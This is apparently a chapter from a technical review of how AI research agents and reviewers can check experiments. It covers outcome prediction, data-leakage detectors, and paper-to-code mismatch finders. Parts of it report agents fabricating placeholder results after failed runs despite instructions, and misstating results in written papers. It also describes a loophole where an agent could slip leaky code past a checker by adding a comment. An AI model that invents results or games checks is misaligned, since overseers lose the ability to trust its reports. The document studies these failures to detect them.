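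OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 proposed the changes and wrote the code for them. For each task, each model proposed 12 ideas: four for the starting solution and two follow-ups for each of the four results. Of the 288 ideas in all, 269 gave usable results. The researchers asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it, but the harmful ones had to be changes that a competent researcher might propose in good faith.

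Five models then predicted the new score from the task description, the current code and score, the idea, and the exact edit. To compare tasks with different metrics, the researchers divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. +1σ is an improvement about as large as the typical spread of those changes.

They plotted predicted changes against actual ones and fitted a straight line for each model. R² measures how closely the points follow the line, from 0 (no linear relation between predictions and results) to 1 (every point on the line). The slope is how much the prediction rises, on average, when the actual change is 1σ larger.

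| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

The models were better at predicting whether a change would help than how much it would help. Many changes altered the result by less than 0.25σ, and the direction of these small differences may have depended on how the data happened to be split. Leaving them out raised every model's accuracy.

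Every slope is below 1, so the models underestimated large changes. When the score improved by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average. A reviewer still should not scale the predictions up, because these slopes give the average prediction for a known change, and a reviewer knows only the prediction. The slope for estimating the actual change from the prediction is R² divided by the original slope. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80, so when it predicts a gain of 1σ, the reviewer should expect about 0.8σ. For the other four models, the same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.75.

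Both statements are true because the predictions are imperfect. Nobody could have foreseen some of the largest gains, so the predictions for them were too low, while some of the largest predictions were too optimistic, so the actual gains fell short of them.

### Why an R² of 0.49 recovers 70% of the best gain

An agent that can run only one idea will pick the one with the highest predicted gain. Bansal and colleagues estimate how good that choice is by assuming that predicted and actual changes follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The correlation r between predicted and actual changes is then the square root of R², which is 0.7 for Opus 5.5.

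If both quantities are measured in standard deviations from their averages, an idea with a prediction of z will have an actual change of r × z on average. The largest of ten random draws from a bell curve is about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so if the agent has ten ideas, the top prediction will typically be about 1.54. With r = 0.7, that idea's actual change will average 0.7 × 1.54, or about 1.08. The actual changes also follow a bell curve, so the largest of the ten will typically be about 1.54.

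> gain of the chosen idea / gain of the best idea = (r × 1.54) / 1.54 = r = √0.49 = 0.70

The 1.54 cancels, so the result is 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 36% for Kimi K3, regardless of the number of ideas.

These percentages measure improvement over the average idea, not over the current score. If the average idea lowers the score by half a standard deviation, the best of ten raises it by 1.04 standard deviations and the chosen one by 0.58, or 56% as much. The bell curve is also a rough fit. If the changes followed it exactly and averaged zero, a model with an R² of 0.49 would predict the direction of a change correctly about 75% of the time, but Opus 5.5 did so 82% of the time. In the data, most changes are close to zero and a few are very large, so whether the agent finds the best idea may depend on one or two unusual cases.

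### Differences between tasks, and the value of more information

As in the study of pairs, accuracy varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Each task had about 34 ideas, so a few large changes can shift these figures considerably.

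How predictable results are depends on more than the task. Both studies included a competition to clean up scanned documents. It was among the easiest for DeepSeek, which picked the better solution in 76% of pairs, but among the hardest for Opus 5.5, whose predictions had an R² of 0.43. Picking the better of two different methods may be much easier than predicting the effect of one edit. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model that answers one kind of question well will also do well on a different question about the same task.

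More reasoning improved the three strongest models' predictions. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 hardly changed. The three strongest models did worse when they saw only the description of the idea and not the code edit. Adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences were within the margin of error.

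The data description had a weak effect in Bansal and colleagues' study, whereas a data report added 4.6 points in Zheng and colleagues' study of pairs. One possible reason is that Bansal and colleagues' models were given the current solution's score, which reflects much of what makes the dataset easy or hard. The models in the study of pairs had no result to start from.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether models predicted better results for their own ideas. For each idea, they measured how far each model's prediction was above that model's fitted line, then compared the model that wrote the idea with the others. Models' predictions for their own ideas were higher by only 0.01σ on this measure, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to 0.08σ. This is good evidence against a large bias in numerical predictions of this kind, but it covers only the three models that wrote ideas and doesn't address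 self-preference in other kinds of judging.

A precise description is usually enough to determine the result. In a further test, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two models' results were within 0.25σ of each other. Some exceptions came from vague ideas that left choices to the model. Others came from failures. In one such failure, which a reviewer could not have foreseen from the plan alone, a model set its own time limit, stopped training early and submitted a trivial prediction.

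### Learning from past experiments

Models can predict better after training on the results of similar experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) asked models to compare research ideas from published papers. GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, with an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the ideas swapped places. After training on 6,000 earlier comparisons, it reached 77%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained this way matched or beat frontier models.

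A model can also predict results better without retraining if its prompt includes records of past experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models. They scored predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the results is exactly right and 0 when it is unrelated to the true order. Claude Opus 5's average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when it was given records from the same research setting. On a different group of tasks, it rose from 0.63 to 0.73 with records only from other settings.

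In one setting, adding records to the prompt improved predictions more than raising the model's reasoning level. The correlation was 0.89 with records at the lowest reasoning level, compared with at most 0.65 without records at any level. Across 13 models, the worst one with records (0.64) slightly outperformed the best one without them (0.62). A team that already keeps logs of its experiments may therefore improve predictions more by adding them to the prompt than by switching to a stronger reviewer.

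Records can also mislead a reviewer who doesn't know what each past result was compared with. One proposed change concerned Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method that copied the results of the most similar records predicted a gain. But the system already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Opus 5 had predicted almost exactly how much worse without using any records.

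The choice of records matters most late in a run. Ji and Ding asked models to compare proposed changes, and counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the two changes swapped places. Early in a run, 82.8% of these verdicts were right. Once three or more successful changes had accumulated, only 56.9% were right, although the models gave consistent verdicts more often (85% of the time, up from 76%). Showing them the whole history raised late accuracy to 70.8%. Showing them only the few most similar attempts, and whether each had worked, raised it to 83.5%.

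This is a problem for confidence thresholds such as FOREAGENT's. Zheng and colleagues found that confidence tracked accuracy over their smaller set of 2,292 pairs, but this may not hold late in a search, when each new change builds on many others. Ji and Ding measured consistency, not stated confidence, and later changes may be harder to judge for other reasons. Still, a team that relies on a threshold should test it separately on late decisions.

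### Adding a short trial run

A reviewer who can't do a full run can still run small experiments. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 pairs of agent-written solutions and asked which solution in each pair would lead to the better result after further work. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right between 65% and 67% of the time when they only read the code. Having a model weigh all three models' reasoning raised this to 69%. Accuracy rose much more when the reviewer could instead run small experiments, reaching 79% with five minutes and 84% with four hours.

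Foster and colleagues then had an agent generate 15 candidates at each step and run only the one the reviewer chose. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, choosing at random scored 0.684, choosing by reading scored 0.711, and choosing after short experiments scored 0.729. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748. Of the possible improvement over random choice, reading achieved about 40% and short experiments about 70%. The difference from random choice was barely statistically significant.

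An agent can also start the full run and stop it early. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave models the first 20% of each training run and a description of what had changed. In experiments on pretraining, where a model first learns from large amounts of text, the best model's forecasts saved at least a third of the training budget compared with continuing whichever runs were ahead. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust an existing model, the forecasts gave no improvement.

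### From a prediction to a judgement of adequacy

Neither of the two main studies tested whether models can judge if an approach is good enough. A model can pick the better of two solutions even when both are poor. In the staircase light example, it would do this by preferring the plain linear classifier to a constant guess.

The two studies' results can be roughly compared by converting correlations into the share of pairs ordered correctly. Under the Gaussian model, a correlation of r means putting two ideas in the right order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 corresponds to about 75% of pairs, and Kimi K3's 0.13 to about 62%, close to DeepSeek's 61.5%. Opus 5.5's higher figure doesn't establish that newer models predict better. Opus 5.5 is much newer than DeepSeek-V3.2, but Kimi K3 is newer too, and the two studies used different solutions and gave the models different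 information.

Predicted magnitudes are more useful for judging adequacy, because a reviewer can compare a predicted score with a known good one. However, the evidence for them covers only single changes. Getting from a mediocre solution to the best achievable one usually takes many changes, and Bansal and colleagues leave predicting whole sequences to future work. They also ran each idea only once, so some of the models' prediction error may be due to random variation between runs.

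Starting from the middle of the leaderboard probably also made the task easier, because solutions there can get much better or much worse, and models are best at predicting the direction of large changes. Close to the noise ceiling, most changes are small, so a reviewer judging whether a strong solution could still be improved will probably be right less than 82% of the time.

An accurate prediction can lead to the wrong verdict. One of the eight tasks was to predict whether a request for a free pizza on Reddit would succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that recorded whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, and the actual gain was 2.75σ. But a request has a giver only if somebody sent the pizza, so the column seems to reveal the answer. A reviewer who approved every change with a large predicted gain would have approved what looks like data leakage.

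For this reason, a reviewer should ask both whether the score would rise and why. To judge whether the current approach is good enough, the reviewer can name a specific alternative, such as gradient-boosted trees in place of a linear model, and predict its score on the same data, which someone can check. If the predicted gain is large, the agent should run the alternative. If it is small, the prediction is too uncertain to prove that the current approach is adequate, but it may justify using the next run for something else.

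## Looking for known faults that raise no error

The column that appeared to reveal the answer in the pizza task is a well-known kind of fault that raises no error. Such faults recur across projects, so a reviewer can search for them directly. A program can trace how data moves through the script, or a model can answer a fixed question about each fault.

### Five faults in one short script

Suppose an agent has to predict which customers will cancel their subscription next month, and about 2% of them do. It writes the script below with scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The comments were added for the reader.

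```python
y = data["cancelled"]
X_all = data.drop(columns="cancelled")         # still contains "final_refund"
X = SelectKBest(k=25).fit_transform(X_all, y)  # picks columns using every row
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)

a = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)
b = RandomForestClassifier().fit(X, y)         # should be X_train, y_train
score_a = a.score(X_test, y_test)              # .score() measures accuracy
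score_b = b.score(X_test, y_test)
print(max(score_a, score_b))                   # chooses and reports on the same rows
```

The column `final_refund` records money that the company returned to customers who left. A model that uses this column will look almost perfect on past data and fail on current customers, who have no refund yet. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting yearly salary from data that includes monthly salary. According to the data-science fellowship programme DSSG's list *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020), such a column is often easy to detect because the model performs perfectly. A column that reveals only part of the answer is harder to notice. The same list names data from the future as the most common source of leakage. In the bicycle-hire task, the day's total number of hires would be an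 example.

The random forest trains on `X` instead of `X_train`, so its training data includes the test customers and their labels. It will probably score higher than the logistic regression whether or not it is the better model. Training and test rows can also overlap when every variable name is correct. Some scripts copy rows from the rare class to give the model more examples of it. If a script does this before the split, copies of one customer can end up in both the training and test sets. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) found another version in published forecasting code that cut a series into overlapping windows and then split the windows. With 24-hour windows that start one hour apart, neighbouring windows share 23 hours of data.

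The last line picks the model with the better test score and reports that score as the result. With two models this does little harm, but agents often try many more. If 50 versions all have a true accuracy of 80% and the test set has 400 rows, each measured score will typically be off by 2 points. The best of the 50 scores will average about 84.5% if the versions' errors are independent. Versions of the same script usually share many errors, which makes the inflation smaller.

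Accuracy is also the wrong metric here, as in the earlier fraud example. A model that finds 80% of the cancellations and wrongly flags 3% of the other customers is 96.7% accurate, so a script that selects models by accuracy would instead pick one that never predicts a cancellation.

### How random data can score 76%

The remaining fault is that the script picks its 25 columns before it splits the data. An example in the scikit-learn documentation shows how much damage this can do. It generates 200 rows, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label of 0 or 1, so there is nothing to learn and any model should score about 50%.

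In the wrong version, the script uses all 200 rows to pick the 25 columns most strongly related to the label, then splits the rows and trains a model on 150 of them. The model scores 76% on the other 50. In the right version, the script splits first and picks the columns using only the 150 training rows, and the model scores 50%.

The 76% comes from chance differences that the script selected for. With about 100 rows in each class, the two classes' averages on a random column typically differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. A difference three times as large occurs in roughly one column in 400, or about 25 of the 10,000 columns, and the script picks those. Each one separates the class averages by at least 0.4 standard deviations across all 200 rows, including the 50 that later become the test set, so what the model learns from the training rows also works on the test rows. If the script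 selects columns using only the training rows, it still finds chance differences, but they do not extend to the test rows.

Other preprocessing steps leak far less. For example, many scripts subtract each column's average before training. If 2,000 of 10,000 rows are for testing, the average over all rows typically differs from the average over the training rows by only 0.005 standard deviations. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) found that removing leakage from real scripts often changed the accuracy only marginally, although they could not test this systematically. A reviewer who finds preprocessing leakage should therefore ask what the step learned from the test rows before dismissing the result.

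The usual remedy is a pipeline, an object that joins the preprocessing steps to the model so that the library fits them all on training rows only:

```python
model = make_pipeline(SelectKBest(k=25), LogisticRegression())
model.fit(X_train, y_train)
```

Code that uses a pipeline can still have preprocessing leakage. Yang and colleagues found pipelines in 5.5% of the notebooks they analysed, and their tool reported preprocessing leakage in 18.1% of those. Often the programmer had left part of the preprocessing outside the pipeline.

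### Two faults in neural-network training

Leakage usually raises the score. Faults in the training code can lower it, and a reviewer may then blame a good approach for a poor result. Two common ones in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, are missing lines:

```python
for x, y in train_batches:
    loss = loss_fn(model(x), y)
    loss.backward()           # adds new gradients to the stored ones
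    optimizer.step()          # missing before backward(): optimizer.zero_grad()

predictions = model(x_test)   # missing before this line: model.eval()
```

The optimiser uses a gradient to set the direction and size of each weight's change. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the previous ones until the program resets them. For example, a model might have one weight, whose best value is 0 and whose gradient equals the weight. If training starts at 4 and each step subtracts half the gradient, the weight goes 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25. Without the reset, it goes 4, 2, −1, −3.5, −4.25 and keeps swinging. A large network may still learn something under these conditions, so the result can look like a mediocre model. Some programmers delay the reset on purpose, to combine several small batches into a large one, so a training step without a reset is not always a fault.

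The second missing line switches the network from training mode to evaluation mode. Many networks use dropout, which randomly turns off some units during training to reduce overfitting. Without the switch, dropout continues during the test, so the same customer can get a different prediction each time. Running the evaluation twice would reveal this. Batch normalisation, another common component, rescales each example in training mode using the averages of its batch, so the prediction for a test customer depends on which others are in the same batch.

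### Results that no experiment produced

An agent can also replace a failed experiment with a number. A simple version looks like this:

```python
try:
    accuracy = run_experiment()
except Exception:
    accuracy = 0.87           # placeholder
```

A program can finish without an error and report a result such as 87% even if the experiment never ran. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is the source of a widely cited estimate that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. The benchmark has 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops, but the estimate comes from ten hand-picked tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten tasks, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%.

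A model reviewer flagged the eight cases after inspecting the code and logs. Human experts, who mainly read the papers, caught some cases because the numbers were implausible. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 where it should have scored about 0.5. Chen and colleagues then examined the agent's logs and found that the agent often made up results after a run failed, even when its instructions forbade this. In a further analysis of two research systems, people checked the evidence model reviewers had gathered and confirmed faked results in more than half of the ten tasks for each system. This procedure can remove false alarms but is unlikely to reveal cases the models missed.

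Agents in other fields have done the same. In *PRBench* (2026), agents had to reproduce physics papers. When their simulations failed, some wrote output files from fixed values or hand-fitted curves, although the instructions prohibited fixed values. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites log analyses showing that agents generated placeholder data and reported it as a successful analysis.

Later measurements show large differences between agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 computer-science papers each, and two of the researchers compared every paper with its code and outputs. The reported results or settings did not match the code or outputs in 5% of papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and 77% by Kimi Code with K2.5. These figures include papers that misstated a setting, so they are not rates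 of invented results.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. A model reviewer passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on integrity. The reviewer was GPT-6 Astra, which had also written 11 of those 21. The pass rate makes the submissions look worse than they were, because a paper failed if it missed a single criterion. On average, GPT-6 Astra's papers met 98% of the integrity criteria and Claude Opus 5.5's met 90%.

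The criteria that failed most often were about whether the paper matched the work. The criteria for fixed values and test-set leakage almost never failed, which could mean that the agents avoided these faults or that the reviewer overlooked them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 reported numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted at least 87% of these misattributed numbers. A reviewer needs more evidence than the script alone to trace a number to the right run.

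The three studies counted different things, so their percentages do not form a trend. They still suggest that 80% is a poor estimate for the best current agents, and that invented numbers are no longer the main problem in those agents' reports.

### Following data through the program

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Yang and colleagues built a tool that looks for three kinds of leakage: preprocessing that learns from test rows, overlap between training and test rows, and repeated use of the test set. It works in four steps:

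1. It translates the script into a list of facts about which variable comes from which.
2. It labels each operation on the data. Filling a gap with a fixed value treats every row separately and is safe. Computing an average or selecting columns combines rows, and oversampling duplicates them, so either can leak. The researchers went through the documentation of common libraries to classify their functions by hand.
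3. It finds the calls that train and evaluate each model, and matches the model to its data. Data that the script evaluates once counts as test data, and data that it evaluates repeatedly counts as validation data.
4. It applies a rule for each kind of leakage.

The rules report preprocessing leakage in the customer script because column selection combines the rows of `X_all`, including those that `X_test` comes from, and the result reaches `X_train`. They report overlap because model `b` trains on `X`, which includes `X_test`. They also report repeated testing because the script scores both models on `X_test` and no other test data remains.

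The refund column and the choice of accuracy as the metric go unreported. Yang and colleagues did not cover features that contain the answer or splits that ignore links between rows, such as training on March to predict February, because finding either requires knowing what the data means.

To measure the tool's accuracy, one researcher labelled 100 notebooks (files that mix code with its output) and consulted a second researcher whenever a label differed from the tool's result. The first label was wrong in seven notebooks, so even an expert looking for leakage can misjudge it. The tool ran on 94 of the notebooks. It reported 41 faults, of which 40 were real (97.6% precision), and missed 19 others (67.8% recall).

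The paper's main result is 92.9% accuracy across three yes-or-no decisions per notebook. The right answer to most of those decisions was "no leakage", so a tool that never reported leakage would have been 79% accurate. Many of the misses had simple causes, such as a library the tool did not support or a model that the notebook saved to a file and reloaded. Agents' projects often spread work across several scripts and files, so the tool may miss more of their faults.

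Yang and colleagues then ran the tool on about 108,000 public notebooks, which took about three seconds per notebook. It reported at least one kind of leakage in 29.6% of the GitHub notebooks and in 16.2% of those labeled as tutorials. In notebooks with preprocessing leakage, the leaking step was on average 293 lines away from the training step. A person reading from top to bottom could easily lose track over that distance, but the tool follows variables however far apart they are.

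LeakageDetector puts this analysis into PyCharm, a Python editor, where it highlights the affected lines and offers repairs. AlOmar and colleagues did not measure its detection accuracy separately; they rely on the earlier figures. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the tool to notebooks in another editor and uses a language model to suggest repairs.

An agent should not apply the automatic repairs unchecked. To repair repeated testing, the first version renames the test variable at each use and leaves a note for the programmer to load new data. If an agent loads the same rows under the new names, the warning may disappear while the fault remains. In the second version's published example, the repaired code selects columns from the new test data but then passes the model the data as it was before the selection.

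Code can still contain faults when a warning-based tool reports none. *An Abstract Interpretation-Based Data Leakage Static Analysis* instead presents a method meant to prove that a script contains no leakage, and tests it on 2,111 Kaggle notebooks. Such a proof covers only the kinds of leakage that the analysis defines.

### Asking about one fault at a time

Static analysis needs hand-written rules for every fault and library. Samsonau's scicode-lint instead uses a strong language model to write questions about the code and a small one to answer them. Its 66 questions cover model training and use, numerical errors, slow code, and reproducibility.

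A strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, first reads a library's documentation and writes a question about a single fault. For preprocessing leakage, the question is whether the code computes statistics, such as an average, from data that includes test rows. The question also includes signs to look for, such as a scaling step before the split, and exceptions, such as statistics that the script loads from a settings file. The model also writes at least three test files with the fault and three without it. Automatic checks then confirm, among other things, that no comment in a test file reveals the answer.

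When someone submits a script, a small model, Qwen3-8B, receives the code followed by one of 66 questions. It reasons about the code and returns a verdict in a fixed format, with an explanation. All 66 prompts run at once, and because they start with the same code, the system processes that part once and reuses the result. A file of nearly 1,000 lines takes about two and a half minutes on one workstation graphics card, and the code never has to be sent off-site.

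Samsonau refined the questions on code from 38 published papers. Another strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each reported fault, and Claude used the errors to rewrite the questions. Over three rounds, precision rose from 20% to 62% as false reports fell from 408 to 45. Valid reports also fell, from 116 to 85, so the stricter questions missed some real faults.

| Code under review | Source of the correct answers | Precision | Recall |
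|---|---|---|---|
| 50 generated scripts with planted faults | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 85% |
| Notebooks: preprocessing leakage | People | 65% | 100% |
| Notebooks: repeated testing | People | 80% | 18% |
| Notebooks: overlapping rows | People | None detected | 0% |
| 38 papers used to refine the questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | Not measured |
| 35 held-out papers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | Not measured |

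The small model was right 97.7% of the time on the test files written for the questions. This is weak evidence of its accuracy on real code, because each file either clearly contains a fault or clearly lacks it, and the developers used these files to improve the questions.

Only the notebook results have human labels, which came from Yang and colleagues. On the notebooks, the small model found all the preprocessing leakage, including cases the static tool missed, but raised many more false alarms. It found fewer than one in five cases of repeated testing, while the static tool found over half. One likely reason is that preprocessing leakage often shows in a single line, while detecting repeated testing requires comparing lines that are far apart. A team could use the small model to flag possible preprocessing leakage and the static tool to flag repeated testing.

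For the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each report was valid. It saw the small model's explanation along with the code, which may have influenced its verdicts. It judged 40 of the 74 reports on the held-out papers valid. The questions about training did much worse, with a precision of 11%. In the 38 papers used for refinement, precision was 24% for the faults that Samsonau rated critical, such as data leakage and missing gradient resets, and about 70% for less serious ones. Precision may be lower on the papers than on the notebooks partly because the faults are rarer there, which reduces the share of reports that are valid.

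The wording of a question can also create a loophole. One exception in the preprocessing question covers code with a comment marking the practice as intentional. This prevents some false alarms when people write the code, but an agent could get code with data leakage accepted by adding such a comment. Removing comments before the check would close the loophole.

### Why passing every check does not make an approach suitable

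Code that passes even the more precise of these tools may still have leakage. Yang and colleagues' tool reported no leakage 241 times across the 94 notebooks, and 19 of those reports (8%) were wrong. A pass from scicode-lint is almost no evidence that rows don't overlap, since it found none of the cases in the labelled notebooks.

Even a perfect detector for every fault on the list would not show whether the approach suits the task. The plain linear classifier for the staircase light can have a clean split, a single use of the test set and an appropriate metric, and still score 70% where 90% is possible. It would pass the detector, as would a script that always predicts the same answer. No line of the classifier's code is wrong, but the model doesn't suit the pattern in the data, and a search for faulty lines doesn't check for that.

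Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in practice. Codex had the fewest mismatches between paper and code, at 5%, but the researchers judged 41% of its papers underpowered, meaning that the experiments were too small to support a strong conclusion. These papers used only one small dataset or a single random seed, for example, or were presented as pilot studies.

Finding a fault does not show that the approach is wrong. A network left in training mode may need only one more line and a new evaluation. A script with data leakage may still contain a good model, but nobody can tell from its score, so it makes sense to check for known faults before comparing the score with a baseline or the noise ceiling. If the customer script prints 99%, that comparison is useless until the agent has removed the refund column, corrected the split and run the script again.

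## Comparing code with the method it is meant to implement

A list of common faults is the same for every project, so it can't cover what a particular program was supposed to do. In the bicycle-hire example, the agent planned to use the time of day, but its script dropped that column. Machine-learning scripts routinely drop columns, so no general check would flag this. A reviewer can find the fault only by comparing the script with the plan.

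The specification can be a plan, a task description or a research paper. Most of the evidence comes from papers and their published code, because papers are detailed and other researchers have already reported many mismatches. Reviewers can compare an agent's report on its own experiment with the code in the same way.

### Three kinds of mismatch

In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 635 mismatches between papers and their code and tested whether 22 models could find them. They counted a mismatch only if it changed the paper's scientific method. They left out ordinary bugs, default settings that a user can change to the paper's values, and routine details such as adding a tiny number to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

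| Type | Example | Share of real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Difference: the code does something else | The paper defines confidence as the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct. The code takes the maximum, so one correct answer in ten gives 1 instead of 0.1. | 55% |
| Paper omission: the code has an important step that the paper lacks | The network includes batch normalisation, which the paper never mentions. | 32% |
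| Code omission: the paper has a step that the code lacks | The paper describes training on original and generated images. The code trains on generated ones only. | 13% |

They also labelled each mismatch by the part of the work it affected: the algorithm, the model, the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the evaluation, the data or the training procedure. Mismatches in the algorithm or the loss made up about half of the real cases.

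Of the 635 mismatches, only 92 are real and the other 543 are synthetic. Some of the real ones came from GitHub reports of problems with published code. A small model narrowed 10,636 reports to 232, and the researchers read those and kept 59. Others came from 171 papers describing attempts to reproduce someone else's work. GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates from these papers, and the researchers kept 65. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each remaining case against the paper and the code, and the researchers settled any disagreements. The synthetic mismatches are mostly changes of a few lines that GPT-5 made to real code from computer science, physics, biology and other fields.

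Each model received a paper and its code and listed the mismatches between them. GPT-OSS 20B then checked whether the list included the known mismatch. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best on the real cases, where each found 43 of the 92 mismatches (46.7%). GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic mismatches, but it had written them itself. It found only 41.3% of the real ones, although it had helped to verify them when given a description of each. Confirming a mismatch that has already been described seems to be much easier than finding it.

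Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 reported mismatches that were not among the known cases. They found that 94% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% of those from GPT-5, two of the stronger models, were valid. A reported mismatch is therefore worth following up, but finding none is weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

### Why some mismatches are hard to find

One of the real cases concerns a network that takes a list of settings as an extra input. According to the paper, two small networks turn the settings into a scale σ and a shift μ, which the main network applies to its internal values f:

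> new f = σ × f + μ

The code first passes the scale σ and the shift μ through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the small networks produce a scale of 2 and a shift of −1, and f is 3. The paper's formula gives 5. In the code, the scale becomes 0.88 and the shift 0.27, giving about 2.9. The paper's method can amplify a value, reverse its sign or lower it, while the code can only shrink it and add something between 0 and 1. The program still runs, and later layers may partly compensate for the restriction.

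A reviewer who looks for each of the paper's statements in the code will find the two small networks, the scale and the shift, and will conclude that everything is there. To notice the sigmoid, the reviewer has to check whether the paper mentions each step in the code. The reviewer must also decide which unmentioned steps matter, since any program contains many that no paper would describe. This makes paper omissions the hardest type to find. Across real and synthetic cases, GPT-5 found 52% of them, compared with 68% of differences and 70% of code omissions.

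Long inputs also lower recall. GPT-5 found 77.5% of mismatches when all the relevant code was within roughly the first 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of the prompt, but 50.7% when some of it came after about 131,000. Nearly all of the relevant files fitted within the model's limit, so the drop came mainly from difficulty reasoning over that much text.

Most of the leading models did worst on the newest papers, which were largely absent from their training data. To see how much the models relied on the paper, Baumgärtner and Gurevych also tested them with only the code. The eight best models still found 20.8% of the real mismatches on average, compared with 39.9% when they had the paper. Summaries of the method that came with some of the code may have helped, but the models may also have memorized the papers during training. A plan that an agent has just written cannot be in a model's training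 data, so recall on agents' own projects could be lower than these figures suggest.

### Checking in both directions

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, built a system of several agents that starts once from the paper and once from the code:

1. An agent lists the paper's claims about the method. A second agent searches the code for each and records a match, a partial match, a mismatch or nothing found.
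2. Two more agents go back over these verdicts. One checks whether each verdict relies on something the paper never stated and, if so, gives a more exact description from the paper. The other then compares the code with that description. They repeat this at most once.
3. Another agent lists notable steps in the code that the paper's claims did not cover, using guidance on which kinds of step usually matter.
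4. A last agent drops the steps that are unimportant for this paper and looks for the rest in the text.

Steps 2 and 4 are meant to limit false alarms. A paper might state only that its authors normalised the data, which allows several methods. An agent that assumes one of them will wrongly report a mismatch when the code uses another. An agent that starts from the code instead reports details that nobody needs to document. In the researchers' example, storing a network's weights at lower precision is an essential detail in a paper about shrinking models, but a trivial one in a paper about a new design for classification.

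The table shows how versions of the system did on the 92 real cases, all using GPT-5.4. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Method | Known mismatches found | Invalid reports |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 54 | 5 |
| One model, told to check in both directions | 59 | 11 |
| Several agents, both directions, no safeguards | 69 | 24 |
| Dude without step 2 | 69 | 10 |
| Dude without the filters in steps 3 and 4 | 75 | 26 |
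| Dude | 74 | 5 |

Dude found 20 more mismatches than a single model did, without producing more invalid reports, and used only 7% more tokens. Its recall was 80.4%, against 58.7% for the single model. Across four models, the gain was largest for paper omissions, averaging 28.5 percentage points. Telling one model to search in both directions helped much less, so dividing the work among agents seems to matter as well as the direction of the search.

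The 80.4% is not comparable with the earlier 46.7%, because Liu and colleagues used a newer model and a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to decide what counted as a match. They also tested the system on 20 recent conference papers, where it reported 45 valid mismatches and 3 invalid ones, while a single model reported 29 valid and 3 invalid. Nobody knows how many mismatches those papers contain, so the test can't measure recall, but it suggests that the gain extends beyond the original dataset.

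### Turning a paper into a rubric

A reviewer can decide beforehand what the code must contain, instead of asking for an open-ended list of mismatches. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) does this for 20 machine-learning papers that agents had to reproduce without seeing the original code. The rubric for each paper, written with one of that paper's authors, is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Each requirement branches into narrower ones, down to items that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these final items, or leaves. Each rubric took several weeks to write and agree on.

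A leaf scores 1 if the submission meets it and 0 if not. Every requirement also has a weight, which reflects its importance relative to the others on the same branch. A parent's score is the weighted average of the scores s below it:

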